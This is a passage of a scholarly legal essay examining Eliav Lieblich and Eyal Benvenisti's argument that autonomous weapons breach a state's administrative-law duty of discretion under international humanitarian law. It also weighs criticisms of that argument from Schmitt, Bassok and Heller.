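# Eliav Lieblich's argument that autonomous weapons breach a duty of discretion

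## Origins, 2009 to 2014: war treated as the exercise of executive power

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. International lawyers have argued for more than a decade about whether armies may use such weapons, and much of that argument concerns whether the weapons can tell fighters from civilians and would kill fewer bystanders than soldiers do. In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti (2016), two Israeli scholars of international law, argued that these weapons are unlawful even if they perform well. They relied on administrative law, which governs how executive authorities use their powers over individuals. An official with power over people has to consider each case, but a programmed weapon fixes the decision in advance. Applying that rule to a battlefield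 requires accepting that an army at war resembles an executive authority, which is not how the law of war traditionally describes it. Scholars developed the case for that premise between 2009 and 2014.

Lieblich works mainly on when states may use force and what they owe the people they use it against. After a law degree at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and a clerkship at the Israeli Supreme Court, Lieblich completed a doctorate at Columbia in 2012, taught in Herzliya until 2016 and then joined Tel Aviv University, where Benvenisti was already a professor. Tel Aviv University's profile lists the Max Planck-Cambridge Prize for International Law (2025), a book on foreign intervention in civil wars (2013) and another with Benvenisti on military occupation (2022). Occupation is the one part of the law of war in which an army openly governs foreigners, so studying it leads easily to the question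 of whether an army that bombs foreigners governs them too. Lieblich's curriculum vitae also lists work as a legal expert for a 2013 UN inquiry into the effects of drone strikes on civilians.

### The rules on civilians and the dispute over a ban

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Its main rules on civilians are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under the rule of distinction (Article 48), the parties must at all times tell civilians from combatants and direct their operations only against military objectives. Soldiers who have surrendered, or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, may not be attacked either. The rule of proportionality (Article 51) forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete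 and direct military advantage anticipated". Under the rule of precautions (Article 57), attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum. The article opens with a broader duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article, points out that these rules allow an attacker to go ahead knowing that civilians will die, so long as the target is military and the attacker respects the other limits. The rules also do not mention autonomous machines, and the dispute began over that omission.

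In November 2012 Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation, published *Losing Humanity*, which predicted that fully autonomous weapons would fail the legal tests and called on governments to ban them. That month the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in 2023. The directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and allowed senior officials to approve exceptions. Lieblich and Benvenisti read it as a de facto moratorium and as evidence that the weapons were coming, since the department was unlikely to restrict weapons it thought unrealistic.

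Michael Schmitt, of the US Naval War College, answered Human Rights Watch within three months. His *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) opened with the maxim that a sword is never a killer, only a tool. In a longer article, *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) argued that existing law was sufficient because it already forbids some conceivable autonomous weapons outright, and the legality of the rest depends on how a commander uses them. They called a ban premature, because no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage, and possibly harmful, because it might forfeit weapons that spare civilians. The law professors Anderson and Waxman took the same position in 2013. Schmitt and Thurnher also expected the United States to give up keeping a human in the loop, because remotely piloted aircraft need scores of people each, an enemy can jam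 their communications, and future combat may move too fast for a human operator.

Lieblich agreed that performance was the wrong ground for a ban. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (Lieblich, 2016), presented at a UN meeting of experts in Geneva in April 2016, described the debate as a loop. When a critic says that machines cannot judge proportionality, an optimist answers that future machines will. When the critic says that machines have no compassion, the optimist points to what human soldiers have done out of fear, prejudice and sadism. Neither can win, because the optimist can always imagine better technology and the critic can always cite the better side of human nature.

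Lieblich finds objections on principle little stronger. People who say that killing by machine violates human dignity whatever the outcome must accept that more deaths caused by people can be preferable to fewer caused by machines. They also borrow their standards from peacetime. Peter Asaro, whom Lieblich cites, had described the essence of due process as a right to question the rules and to appeal to informed human rationality. That description fits a courtroom, but it does not explain why the same standard should apply to attacks in war, such as an artillery barrage.

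The first of these complaints also applies to Lieblich. The Geneva statement would constrain autonomous weapons "even if such weapons would perform reasonably" under humanitarian law, so he has yet to answer the case of the machine that saves lives. The premise about governance answers the second complaint by giving a reason why peacetime standards might apply to an army abroad.

### From a collective enemy to individuals under power

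Lieblich wants to replace an older view of war as a violent contest between two collectives. Under the Lieber Code, the instructions issued to the Union army in 1863, citizens of a hostile country counted as part of the enemy and so were expected to bear the hardships of war. On this view, what a particular person did or deserves is irrelevant, and a state owes the other side's civilians nothing resembling due process. Lieblich concedes that if this view were still correct, objections from justice and dignity would not apply to autonomous weapons.

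The older picture of war as an engagement between sovereigns was perhaps sustainable when most wars were between comparable states and each population had its own government. Lieblich argued that most wars are now between a state and an armed group, often with an advanced military fighting in a failing state or territory. The civilians there have no accountable sovereign to protect them. The attacker decides their fate and is also, by default, the party still able to protect them. Lieblich derived from this gap what the statement calls "diagonal" responsibilities. Horizontal obligations are those between equal states, vertical ones are those a government owes its own people, and diagonal ones are those a state owes individuals on the other side of a war. Once such duties exist, Lieblich argued, an attack looks less like an engagement between sovereigns and more like executive action against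 individuals, and the law on executive action applies to it.

That last step is rather hasty, because being the only available protector can create a duty to protect without bringing in administrative law. A captain who comes upon a drowning swimmer may be the only person able to help, and has a duty to do so, but nobody thinks that the captain governs the swimmer. The argument is stronger if it rests on the attacker's power instead. A state that picks out people to kill is plainly using power over them, whether or not anyone else can protect them, and administrative law exists to discipline that kind of power. Lieblich's statement combines the two grounds, but only the second still applies when the enemy is a functioning state that can protect its own people.

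The premise draws on several earlier works, some of which support it better than others. In *Rethinking the Divide Between Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello*, Benvenisti (2009) argued that the law of war had assumed that armies can separate military from civilian targets, and that a campaign has a clear objective, such as taking territory. Armed groups undermine both assumptions. An army with nothing tangible to capture is tempted to kill or seize as many opponents as it can, or to intimidate the population behind them. Benvenisti proposed that the reasons for going to war should count in judging how an army fights it. The article doesn't offer a theory of administrative duties, but Lieblich's statement cites it for the idea of diagonal responsibility.

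Lieblich's own first contribution was "Show us the Films", a November 2011 conference paper that became an article in 2012. It dealt with states' duty to disclose information collected by their advanced weapons. The Geneva statement cites it as a source for the view of war as governance. The connection makes sense because citizens demand such disclosure from a public authority, whereas enemies do not normally demand it from each other.

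The phrase comes from *War is Governance* (Benvenisti and Cohen 2013), a working paper that appeared in the *Michigan Law Review* the following year. The paper supports the idea less than its title suggests. Benvenisti and Amichai Cohen asked why states at war accept legal limits, and answered that governments need help controlling their own armies. Citizens delegate to politicians, politicians to generals and generals to soldiers, and at each level those who delegate cannot fully see what those below them are doing. International rules help because outsiders watch for breaches. The Red Cross, for instance, reports violations in confidence to the government whose troops committed them, and so tells that government things its own army might hide.

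The "governance" in that article is a state's governance of its own forces, and the protection of civilians is largely a by-product. Benvenisti and Cohen write that moral concerns entered the law as "an afterthought", when they suited the interest in control, and conclude that states with massive armies gain most from the law. This account does not by itself establish a duty owed to an enemy civilian, but their closing pages offer a little support for one. They argue that because soldiers and officials dominated the drafting, judges should read the law critically and give weight to the interests the drafters left out. A reader who accepts that advice has some justification for interpreting "constant care" more broadly than its drafters intended.

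Lieblich and Benvenisti combined these ideas in "A Regulatory Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems", a paper they presented on 25 April 2014 at a conference on autonomous weapons at the European University Institute in Florence. By September they had posted a draft with a new title, *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014). It described modern warfare as administrative action and argued that autonomous weapons compromise both the duty to exercise discretion before acting and the right to due process.

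In the abstract of the draft, Lieblich and Benvenisti predicted that in "virtually all instances" where armies were likely to use autonomous weapons, advanced militaries would be fighting unaccountable armed groups among unprotected civilians in failing states. Administrative law, they wrote, would apply "mainly in such situations". In the abstract of the finished chapter, two years later, they reached a broader conclusion, though their main reason for it still concerned asymmetric war. They called modern warfare in general an exercise of executive power against individuals, described the problem as "especially acute" in asymmetric settings, and extended the argument, with an "arguably", to enemy combatants.

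### Foreigners abroad, and wars between states

Administrative law developed inside states, for people living under their rule, so Lieblich has to explain why it should protect a villager on another continent. Part of the answer is control. Human rights law once tied a state's duties closely to its territory, but courts and UN bodies have loosened that tie. Lieblich cites *Al-Skeini* (2011), in which the European Court of Human Rights held Britain answerable for the deaths of Iraqi civilians during its security operations in Basra, and argues that the duties can therefore begin before an attacker fully controls the ground. This is right but limited, because British soldiers were patrolling Basra and had taken responsibility for its security, whereas an aircraft that crosses a valley for an hour has much less control.

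Benvenisti (2013) used the idea of trusteeship to extend the argument. *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* compares the old idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate, cut off from its neighbours by rivers or deserts. Benvenisti argued that this picture fails in a crowded world, where a sovereign must weigh the interests of outsiders whom its decisions affect. In a first version of the paper, Benvenisti (2011) placed this duty on states even where no treaty imposes it. Because empires once used the language of trusteeship to justify conquest, Benvenisti explained in a symposium on the blog Opinio Juris (2013) that this new form of trusteeship gives no state a licence to intervene, but gives affected foreigners a voice in the intervening state's decisions. In the same symposium, McCrudden (2013) noted that one can consider the argument in the abstract or test the intuitions behind it.

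War is a hard test of the theory because people about to be bombed can't take part in the decision, so somebody else has to consider their interests for them. The 2011 version refers to states "forming national policies", so a defence ministry could say that it weighed the interests of foreign civilians with great care when it approved the weapon's software and owes them nothing further. To rule that out, Lieblich and Benvenisti need the separate duty to consider each case. The general idea has meanwhile gained some standing. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, notes that the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 opinion on climate change, and argues that the opinion supports the theory in several respects. However, the court was writing about obligations to future generations, not targeting.

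Lieblich's remaining answer is the simplest and probably the best. It relies on a principle of equal moral worth, which he takes from the philosopher David Luban. Under this principle, a state need not treat enemy civilians exactly as it treats its own, but it may not fall below a minimum by treating them in a way it would never treat its own. The test is therefore whether a government would use autonomous weapons where they might hit its own citizens. Lieblich thought that some states had already decided they would not, and pointed to a 1995 European data protection directive that gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The directive is a weak example because it expressly excluded defence and state security, but the test doesn't depend on that example or on who controls the territory.

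Lieblich and Benvenisti built their international argument on the premise that war is an exercise of executive power. Lawyers in Israel, whose legal system the two scholars know best, still disagree about that premise. Libman (2021), a former chief military prosecutor of Israel, wrote about a 2018 case in which human rights groups challenged the army's rules for opening fire at the Gaza border. Libman sets out opposing approaches to whether an operational decision should be treated like any other decision of an administrative authority.

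The war in Libya later fitted their prediction about where armies would use these weapons, but the war in Ukraine has not. A UN report, excerpted in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes an offensive near Tripoli in March 2020, during Libya's civil war, in which drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating fighters. The wording doesn't make clear which of the two attacked. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* reports broad use of increasingly autonomous systems in Ukraine, in a war between two states with organised armies. The article argues that when the aim is to destroy tanks and radars, telling lawful from unlawful targets is mostly a matter of recognising objects. It accepts that an anti-tank weapon might hit a civilian bulldozer, and leaves it to the commander to weigh that risk before launch.

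In such a war the argument from the missing sovereign fails. Ukrainians have a government that protects them and answers to them, so Russia is not their protector by default. Lieblich replied in 2016 that battlefields free of civilians are rare. That is true of Ukraine as well, but the presence of civilians does not mean they lack a sovereign, which was the basis for the diagonal duties. Much more of the premise survives if it rests on power over individuals and on equal moral worth, because a Russian weapon that selects a person in Kharkiv exercises the same power over that person whether or not Ukraine has a working government. The 2014 abstract did not cover Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons on its own territory, where many of the civilians at risk are its own citizens. Ukraine already owes them the ordinary duties of a government, so diagonal duties are not needed.

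## The 2016 argument: why a programmed weapon cannot exercise discretion

An army that holds executive power over the people it attacks may still use that power lawfully, so Lieblich and Benvenisti had to show that a state misuses it by leaving the final decision to a weapon. They made this case in their Cambridge chapter and in a Hebrew article, *Robot Warfare and the Problem of Bound Discretion* (2016), and Lieblich summarised it for the experts in Geneva on 14 April 2016. The programme from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2016), listed Lieblich in the session on human rights and ethics rather than those on humanitarian law, which suits an argument that starts outside the law of war. According to UNODA, the meeting was informal and could at most agree on recommendations for further work, so it could not make law.

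Lieblich did not number the steps of the argument, but they come to this:

1. A state that uses force against individuals in war exercises executive power over them.
2. An authority with executive power over individuals has a duty of discretion: it must decide each case on its own facts, and may not bind itself in advance.
3. In an attack, this duty continues until the last moment before the attacker uses force.
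4. When an autonomous weapon attacks, no person decides anything at that moment, so only the weapon could exercise the discretion.
5. Discretion requires metacognition, the ability to examine and revise one's own reasoning, and machines do not have it.
6. Therefore a state that lets an autonomous weapon make the final decision to attack a person breaches its duty, even if the weapon performs well.

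The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The argument depends on the claim about timing, because without it a state could exercise all the discretion it owes when it approves the software or when a commander launches the weapon.

### What the duty requires

Lieblich defines exercising discretion as considering each decision in light of the goals of the rule that grants the power to decide, and the rights and interests of the people affected in the specific circumstances. For example, a licensing officer who rejects every applicant with a criminal record, without considering what the offence was or how long ago it happened, has discretion but isn't exercising it.

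Lieblich gives two reasons for the duty. The first is that respect for human dignity requires the executive to consider a person's own case before acting against that person. The second is that people cannot foresee complicated situations well enough to settle them in advance, so an authority that never adjusts will decide badly in the long run, even if its fixed rule happens to give a good result in a particular case. Lieblich argues that autonomous weapons breach the duty on both grounds. The program does not consider the person it may kill, who is merely "factored" into a process that others settled beforehand, and war is among the most complex and changeable human situations.

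Only the argument from respect can support the claim that these weapons are unlawful however well they perform. The argument from better decisions is a prediction about results. If years of records showed that a weapon with a fixed program harmed fewer civilians than commanders who adjusted constantly, the prediction would be wrong, and the debate would return to the dispute over future technology that Lieblich wanted to avoid. Those records would not refute the argument from respect, but it has the same problem that Lieblich saw in other objections from dignity, which is that more civilians may die so that somebody considers each case.

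### The legal basis

Lieblich argues that the duty of constant care in Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I resembles a duty of discretion, and that lawyers should interpret it with the help of administrative law. Lieblich does not claim that humanitarian law states a duty of discretion explicitly. A speaker at the Sanremo roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, IIHL (2021), divided Article 57 into seven components and listed constant care separately from the duty to verify targets. This slightly supports Lieblich's argument, because it suggests that constant care adds something to the specific precautions that follow it.

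Lieblich cites two of those precautions to support the claim that the duty lasts throughout an attack. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires attackers to verify targets, and Article 57(2)(b) requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The rule on cancelling supports the claim better, because it makes sense only if somebody is still paying attention after the attack has begun. But it does not specify to whom the mistake must become apparent. A manufacturer could argue that a weapon complies if it detects a school bus and turns away. Lieblich needs the premise from administrative law to exclude that reading, so the treaty alone does not establish the duty.

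Article 57 also protects only civilians. For enemy soldiers, the argument has to rest on its other legal basis, the ban on arbitrary killing in human rights law, which protects everyone. Lieblich holds that acting on bound discretion is arbitrary in itself, so killing by a fixed program would be arbitrary. But the International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the law of armed conflict determines which killings in war are arbitrary. If that law lets an army shoot an enemy soldier on sight, calling the killing arbitrary because a machine did it assumes what Lieblich has to prove.

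### What *British Oxygen* allows

Lieblich cites the House of Lords' decision in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970) as authority for the rule against binding discretion. The Industrial Development Act 1966 provided that the Board of Trade "may" make grants towards new industrial plant, ordinarily at 20 per cent of the cost. British Oxygen sold gases in metal cylinders that cost it about £20 each. It had spent more than £4 million on them in three years, so a grant at the ordinary rate would have come to over £800,000. But the Board had a rule against making grants for any item that cost less than £25. The company argued that an authority with discretion was not entitled to adopt such a rule.

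The company lost on that point. Lord Reid, with whom three of the other four judges agreed, saw no great difference between a policy and a rule. He said a ministry that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly have developed a policy precise enough to be called a rule. He had no objection to this if the authority remained "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say", though it need not hold an oral hearing. The Minister's officials had met this requirement by considering everything the company put to them. Viscount Dilhorne doubted that even this was always necessary. It seemed to him "somewhat pointless" to make the Board consider applications that were bound to fail under its policy, though people could still ask it to change the policy.

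This is much less than a duty to decide each case on its own facts. A defence ministry could describe its targeting software as a precise policy that officials developed after studying thousands of engagements and will revise if anyone brings them a good argument. On Viscount Dilhorne's view, revising it between missions might be enough. Lieblich correctly cites the case in a footnote as an example of the prohibition on fettering discretion, but the authority won even though it had decided nearly every application in advance.

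Lord Reid's condition is more useful to Lieblich than the result of the case. British Oxygen could write to the Board, wait for an answer and go to court, and if the Board changed its mind it could pay later. A person under attack has no way to apply, and nobody can reverse the decision afterwards. A willingness to listen therefore helps the target only if it operates before the strike. The target will usually "say" something through a fact that an observer could notice, such as raised hands or a stretcher. Programmers can have the weapon look for facts they foresee, but Lord Reid's condition concerns something new, which by definition they have not foreseen.

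*British Oxygen* thus supports a narrower argument than Lieblich's. A state may settle its targeting policy in advance and in great detail, but an unforeseen fact must still be able to change the outcome. This argument is easier to defend, and a weapon that spends hours out of contact with its operators still fails the requirement. A court might also demand more of a state using such a weapon, because the grants in *British Oxygen* were a benefit to which, Lord Reid found, the Act gave nobody a right, whereas everyone has a right not to be killed arbitrarily.

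Lieblich's other example from peacetime law, the European data protection directive of 1995, has a similar limit. Article 15 of Directive 95/46 gave people a right against purely automated decisions, but it also permitted such decisions if a law authorised them and protected the person's interests. For decisions involving a contract, its example of a safeguard was an arrangement that let people put their point of view. European states had accepted automated decisions on terms quite close to Lord Reid's.

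### Why a program cannot listen

Lieblich argues that a program, however many rules and exceptions it contains, cannot judge whether its rules suit the case in front of it. Suppose that programmers instruct a weapon to attack people who carry rocket tubes near a known launch site, and that farmers in the area then start laying irrigation pipe. A human observer might notice that tubes are suddenly everywhere, wonder whether the description still picks out fighters, and stop relying on it. The weapon would keep applying it. The programmers could have added a test for irrigation pipe only if they had thought of it beforehand, and the same is true of every further exception. Lieblich therefore calls the discretion bound, meaning that whatever discretion anyone exercised ended when the programming did.

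Lieblich's phrase "pre-programmed algorithms" fits rules that people wrote by hand, but many current systems learn their criteria from data. Learning does not obviously give these systems discretion. If it stops before launch, the weapon's response to each situation is as fixed as it would be under handwritten rules, though its owners may not know what that response is. Lieblich allows for this, noting in a footnote that a weapon can follow rigid programming and still be unpredictable.

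The argument is conditional. In the words of the Geneva statement, the weapons are unlawful "as long as" they are incapable of human-like metacognition, and Lieblich and Benvenisti wrote in the chapter's abstract that machines would lack true discretion "at least in the foreseeable future". On this account, a machine that could examine and revise its own reasoning would be able to satisfy the duty. Lieblich therefore differs from people who think that killing by machine is wrong whatever the machine is like. He had complained that optimists about technology can answer any objection by imagining a better machine, but they can answer this one too, by imagining a machine with metacognition. To prove their case, they would need evidence about how the machine reasons, because a low casualty rate would not be enough.

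### Programmers and commanders

Schmitt and Thurnher had argued that people do exercise discretion over an autonomous weapon, only earlier, when they program it and when a commander decides to use it. Lieblich answered that relying on the programmers' discretion is exactly the problem, because the duty applies in real time and they have finished their work by then. This is a good answer if one already accepts that the duty lasts until the final moment, but otherwise it only restates the premise. *British Oxygen* gives some support to those who reject that premise.

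The reply about commanders is a dilemma. A commander who cannot predict what the weapon will do does not exercise discretion over its actions by launching it. Lieblich adds that people's tendency to rely heavily on a computer's decisions when they are available makes this worse. If the commander can foresee exactly how the weapon will behave, it must be too simple to meet the complex standards of humanitarian law. If someone can substantially adjust it until the last minute, it may not be autonomous.

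Logically, this is the weakest of Lieblich's answers, because a simple weapon can be lawful in the right place. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* notes that a broad definition of autonomous weapons includes anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the signals of enemy radars. Such a missile has no understanding of proportionality and needs none if the commander knows that the only radar of that type within range stands on an empty hill. The commander makes the legal judgment by choosing where and when to fire, and can make it because the missile is predictable. Predictability is also a matter of degree. A commander may know that a weapon will attack only armoured vehicles inside a certain valley without knowing which one it will hit. The dilemma does apply to a weapon that searches for people in a town, where a description simple enough to be predictable would be very bad at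 distinguishing fighters from residents.

Another proposal is to program the weapon to freeze when it meets a situation too complex for it. Lieblich replied that recognising a situation as complex is itself a substantive decision that requires discretion. In the irrigation pipes example, the weapon would not have detected any uncertainty. But his reply does not distinguish between freezing unnecessarily and attacking wrongly. A weapon that freezes too often lets some enemies escape, which is a military disadvantage but wrongs no civilian. A cautious designer could make freezing the default and permit attacks only under narrow conditions. The weapon would then make far fewer wrongful attacks in which it detected no uncertainty, though it would still make some.

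### Shells, mines and weapons that wait

Artillery is a harder case because nobody can call a shell back once it leaves the barrel. The gunner's discretion is therefore as bound as any programmer's, yet nobody thinks that makes artillery unlawful. Lieblich replied that the time between firing and impact is negligible and circumstances are very unlikely to change within it, whereas an autonomous weapon would probably operate for long periods. Lieblich added that a shell does not purport to exercise discretion; it follows simple physical rules, so human discretion at launch is generally enough.

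In an invented example, an observer at noon sees two fighters with a mortar in a walled yard and no civilians nearby. In one version, the commander fires a shell that lands 40 seconds later. In the other, the commander launches a weapon that circles over the district for six hours and attacks anyone it identifies as handling a mortar. If civilians turn up at random, on average once every six hours, the chance that some arrive is about 1 in 540 while the shell is in the air and about 63 per cent while the weapon is circling. Suppose that by two o'clock the fighters have gone and a family fleeing the next village has taken shelter in the yard. The father drags the abandoned mortar away from the door, and the weapon identifies him as handling a mortar and attacks. Nobody considered the father, because he was not there when the commander decided to launch the weapon.

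The figures support Lieblich's distinction, but only as a difference of degree. If the weapon circled for only 40 seconds, the chance of new arrivals would be the same as for the shell. If the objection rests on elapsed time, an army could comply by limiting how long its weapons search, or by keeping a radio link so that an operator who saw the family could call off the attack. The argument would then restrict long, unsupervised searches among civilians but leave many autonomous weapons lawful.

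Lieblich's remark about what a shell does not purport to do leads to a better distinction, although the statement covers it more briefly. The commander who fires the shell has decided to attack those two men in that yard, whereas the commander who launches the circling weapon has approved a description without yet knowing who will fit it. That difference remains even if the search lasts 40 seconds, because the weapon still selects the person. It also fits the argument from respect, which concerns whether anyone considered the individual, more closely than the length of the flight does.

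Landmines have both features, since they wait for years and injure whoever steps on them. Lieblich accepted the comparison and suggested that mines are perhaps indiscriminate because they bind discretion. A 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines for the states that joined it, but mines designed to destroy vehicles remain lawful under restrictions, which is hard to explain if binding discretion is unlawful in itself. Lieblich also argued that mines are in one respect less dangerous than autonomous weapons. A reasonable commander knows that a mine is stupid and limits its use accordingly, but may treat a sophisticated weapon's apparent discretion as a substitute for their own. This is plausible, but it depends on how commanders behave, which training might change.

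### Battlefields without civilians, and robots that rescue

Schmitt and Thurnher held that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if it has no lawful use. Using an autonomous weapon in a desert or on the open sea, where only combatants are present, looks lawful. Lieblich and Benvenisti therefore need a duty of discretion towards enemy soldiers as well if they are to call the weapons unlawful without qualification, as the title of their chapter does.

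Lieblich argued cautiously that attackers owe enemy soldiers a duty of discretion. A state still owes the ordinary duties of an executive authority to a known terrorist who threatens it, so fighting against a state does not by itself end the state's duties to the person fighting. The usual moral justification for killing soldiers is that they pose a threat. Lieblich reasoned that if the threat matters at all, the attacker must keep at least a "kernel of discretion" to notice when a soldier doesn't pose one. Some scholars also argue that armies should, when possible, capture enemy soldiers instead of killing them. Lieblich granted that this is perhaps a view about what the law should become.

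This answer has less support in existing law than the others. As Lieblich acknowledged, the law traditionally allows an army to attack enemy combatants because of their status. The answer is well supported only where it relies on the rule against attacking people who have surrendered or are out of action because of wounds, which applies in a desert as much as in a city. A weapon that cannot recognise a surrender is a serious legal problem. But recognising surrender is a much narrower task than exercising discretion, and a state might comply with the rule in other ways, for instance by using the weapon only against submarines or aircraft in flight. Lieblich also replies that battlefields without civilians are rare. That may justify tight limits on where armies use the weapons, but it does not make using them in the open sea unlawful. The argument also does not cover a ship's gun that automatically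 shoots down incoming missiles, since nobody is inside them and Lieblich's conclusion is limited to decisions that affect human lives.

The last case concerns a robot that rescues people from dangerous places and carries a weapon to protect itself. Lieblich thought it unreasonable to let a machine kill merely to preserve itself, since that would amount to a right to kill in defence of property. The robot's defence might make sense as an extension of the right to life of the person it is rescuing. If someone tries to destroy the robot on its way to a trapped man, the attacker is in effect killing the man, and the robot could be justified in killing the attacker to save him. Lieblich added that, in real life, recognising such a situation takes significant discretion, and the case merges with the question of whether police may use such weapons. Acheson (2016), in *Out from the shadows*, a report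 on that day's session, recorded that Lieblich and Christof Heyns, the UN expert on unlawful killings, both worried about what would happen if a weapon programmed for war ended up in law enforcement. The worry is reasonable, because police may normally kill only to stop a grave and immediate threat, and a program that identifies enemy fighters does not check for such a threat.

This is a sound practical answer, but it fits badly with the argument from respect. Lieblich accepts that the robot could be justified in killing the attacker if the facts were as described, although no one with true discretion would have considered the attacker's case. Discretion in this example is a way of getting the facts right. If that is its only purpose, a machine could fulfil it by establishing the facts more reliably than a person, and the objection would again depend on how well the machine performs.

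## Criticism and revision, 2016 to 2026: soldiers, machines and the freedom not to kill

Lieblich and Benvenisti compared a weapon that cannot exercise discretion with a soldier who can. Bassok (2020) made the most direct criticism of their chapter in *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, an essay on the Cornell Law Review's website. Bassok argued that soldiers under orders do not exercise administrative discretion either, and that Lieblich and Benvenisti had failed to understand what an order is.

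Bassok, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, relied on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an order gives a soldier an "exclusionary" reason, meaning a reason to disregard other reasons. Suppose a private has orders to guard the north bridge but thinks the south bridge matters more. The private has to set that opinion aside rather than weigh it against the order. An official exercising discretion, by contrast, has to take such considerations into account. In Bassok's view, a soldier who reviewed every order in that way would not be under orders, so the obedient soldier is much like the machine.

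### Orders that a soldier must refuse

Soldiers must still refuse some orders. In many countries a soldier who commits a crime under orders has a defence unless the order was manifestly unlawful, and Article 33 of the International Criminal Court's statute contains a similar rule. Bassok (2016), in *Missing in Action*, distinguished two tests of what "manifestly" means, which courts tend to conflate. The first is whether an ordinary person who thought about the order would find it obviously illegal, and the second is whether the order is morally revolting. If a major tells a driver to break the speed limit by 10 miles an hour to be back in time for a routine activity, the order is obviously illegal but not morally revolting, so it meets only the first test.

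The revulsion test is best known from Israel. In 1956, Israeli border police at Kafr Qasim shot villagers coming home from work who did not know that a curfew was in force. The military court that tried the case likened the illegality of a manifestly unlawful order to a black flag flying above it, and described that illegality as "piercing the eye and revolting the heart". Legal training doesn't help anyone recognize such an order. Bassok argued that soldiers differ from autonomous weapons in this capacity for revulsion, rather than in any capacity for administrative reasoning.

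An Israeli practice known as the early warning procedure gives this some support. Between 2002 and 2005, soldiers would ask a Palestinian resident to walk to a neighbour's house and tell a wanted man inside to come out. Military lawyers and the Attorney General had approved the procedure, and the army used it hundreds of times before the Supreme Court ruled it illegal. Given that approval, a soldier who thought about legality had every reason to obey, but one who felt sick at sending a bystander towards possible gunfire might have refused, and would have been right. Bassok concluded that Lieblich and Benvenisti's theory has an awkward implication, because it would no longer distinguish soldiers from machines if lawyers cleared every order by the standards of administrative law.

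Bassok is right about the private at the bridge, but the reply is limited because the defence of superior orders settles only whether a court may punish a soldier. It does not make the killing lawful, and a state can be responsible for an attack even if no soldier goes to prison. Bassok acknowledged in 2016 that the duty to obey and the defence to punishment are conceptually different, but treated them together because the difference means little to a soldier facing an order. That is reasonable for the soldier, but Lieblich and Benvenisti's duty binds the state, for which the difference matters a great deal.

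A state can also meet the duty without asking every private to reconsider the war. The commander weighs the reasons for an attack, and the soldier follows the order without weighing them again. The soldier's obedience is tolerable because somebody else has considered the attack. But when a weapon selects a person hours after launch, nobody has considered an attack on that person.

An order also cannot exclude every reason. Suppose a pilot with orders to bomb a warehouse sees children filing into it. Article 57(2)(b) requires the attack to stop if it becomes apparent that the harm to them would be excessive, and the pilot cannot rely on the commander's earlier judgment to continue. This exception is narrow, since the pilot may not turn back merely because the strike seems like bad strategy. Bassok therefore defeats the broad claim that soldiers exercise constant discretion over the merits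 of their orders. That leaves the narrower requirement, supported by *British Oxygen*, that an unforeseen fact must still be able to change the outcome.

Bassok's own distinction has a different weakness. *Missing in Action* emphasises that soldiers who refused to join massacres often spoke of having seen the victims, and that fewer and fewer soldiers see them. *The Legal Takeover of the Manifestly Unlawful Order Doctrine in Israel* (Bassok 2023), an article for the website Just Security, repeated the objection to Lieblich and Benvenisti and discussed an Israeli airstrike of 9 May 2023. The strike killed three senior members of Islamic Jihad in their homes, along with ten civilians, three of them children. Eli Bachar, a former chief legal adviser to Israel's security service, thought a black flag had flown over the order. Ran Goren, a former deputy commander of the air force, had argued a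 few days earlier that pilots cannot check each mission for a black flag and have to rely on the chain of command and its lawyers, though a pilot's conscience would recognise a true black flag unprompted.

Bassok doubted that revulsion could still restrain killing when the intelligence officer only supplies information, the lawyer only approves the strike and the pilot only fires. If that is correct, revulsion distinguishes infantrymen from machines but hardly distinguishes bomber crews from them, and autonomous aircraft will mostly replace people who already see very little of those they kill.

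Neither Lieblich nor Benvenisti appears to have answered Bassok in print, and the 2023 article mentions no reply from them. Grimal and Pollard have since considered the related question of whether a robot should refuse a manifestly unlawful order. A machine could plausibly apply the test of obvious illegality, which requires knowledge of the rules and some sense of the situation, but it could apply the test of revulsion only if it could feel revulsion.

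### How well soldiers use their judgment

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at Copenhagen, doubts that soldiers are good at using discretion, whereas Bassok doubted that they are allowed to use it. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller argued that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and acts on the conclusion. He cites Lieblich and Benvenisti's chapter in support rather than replying to it, for example on the point that drones and cruise missiles allow killing without personal risk as much as autonomous weapons do. But his evidence is relevant to their claim that discretion requires the ability to examine and revise one's own reasoning, because many of his examples concern people who had that ability and did not use it.

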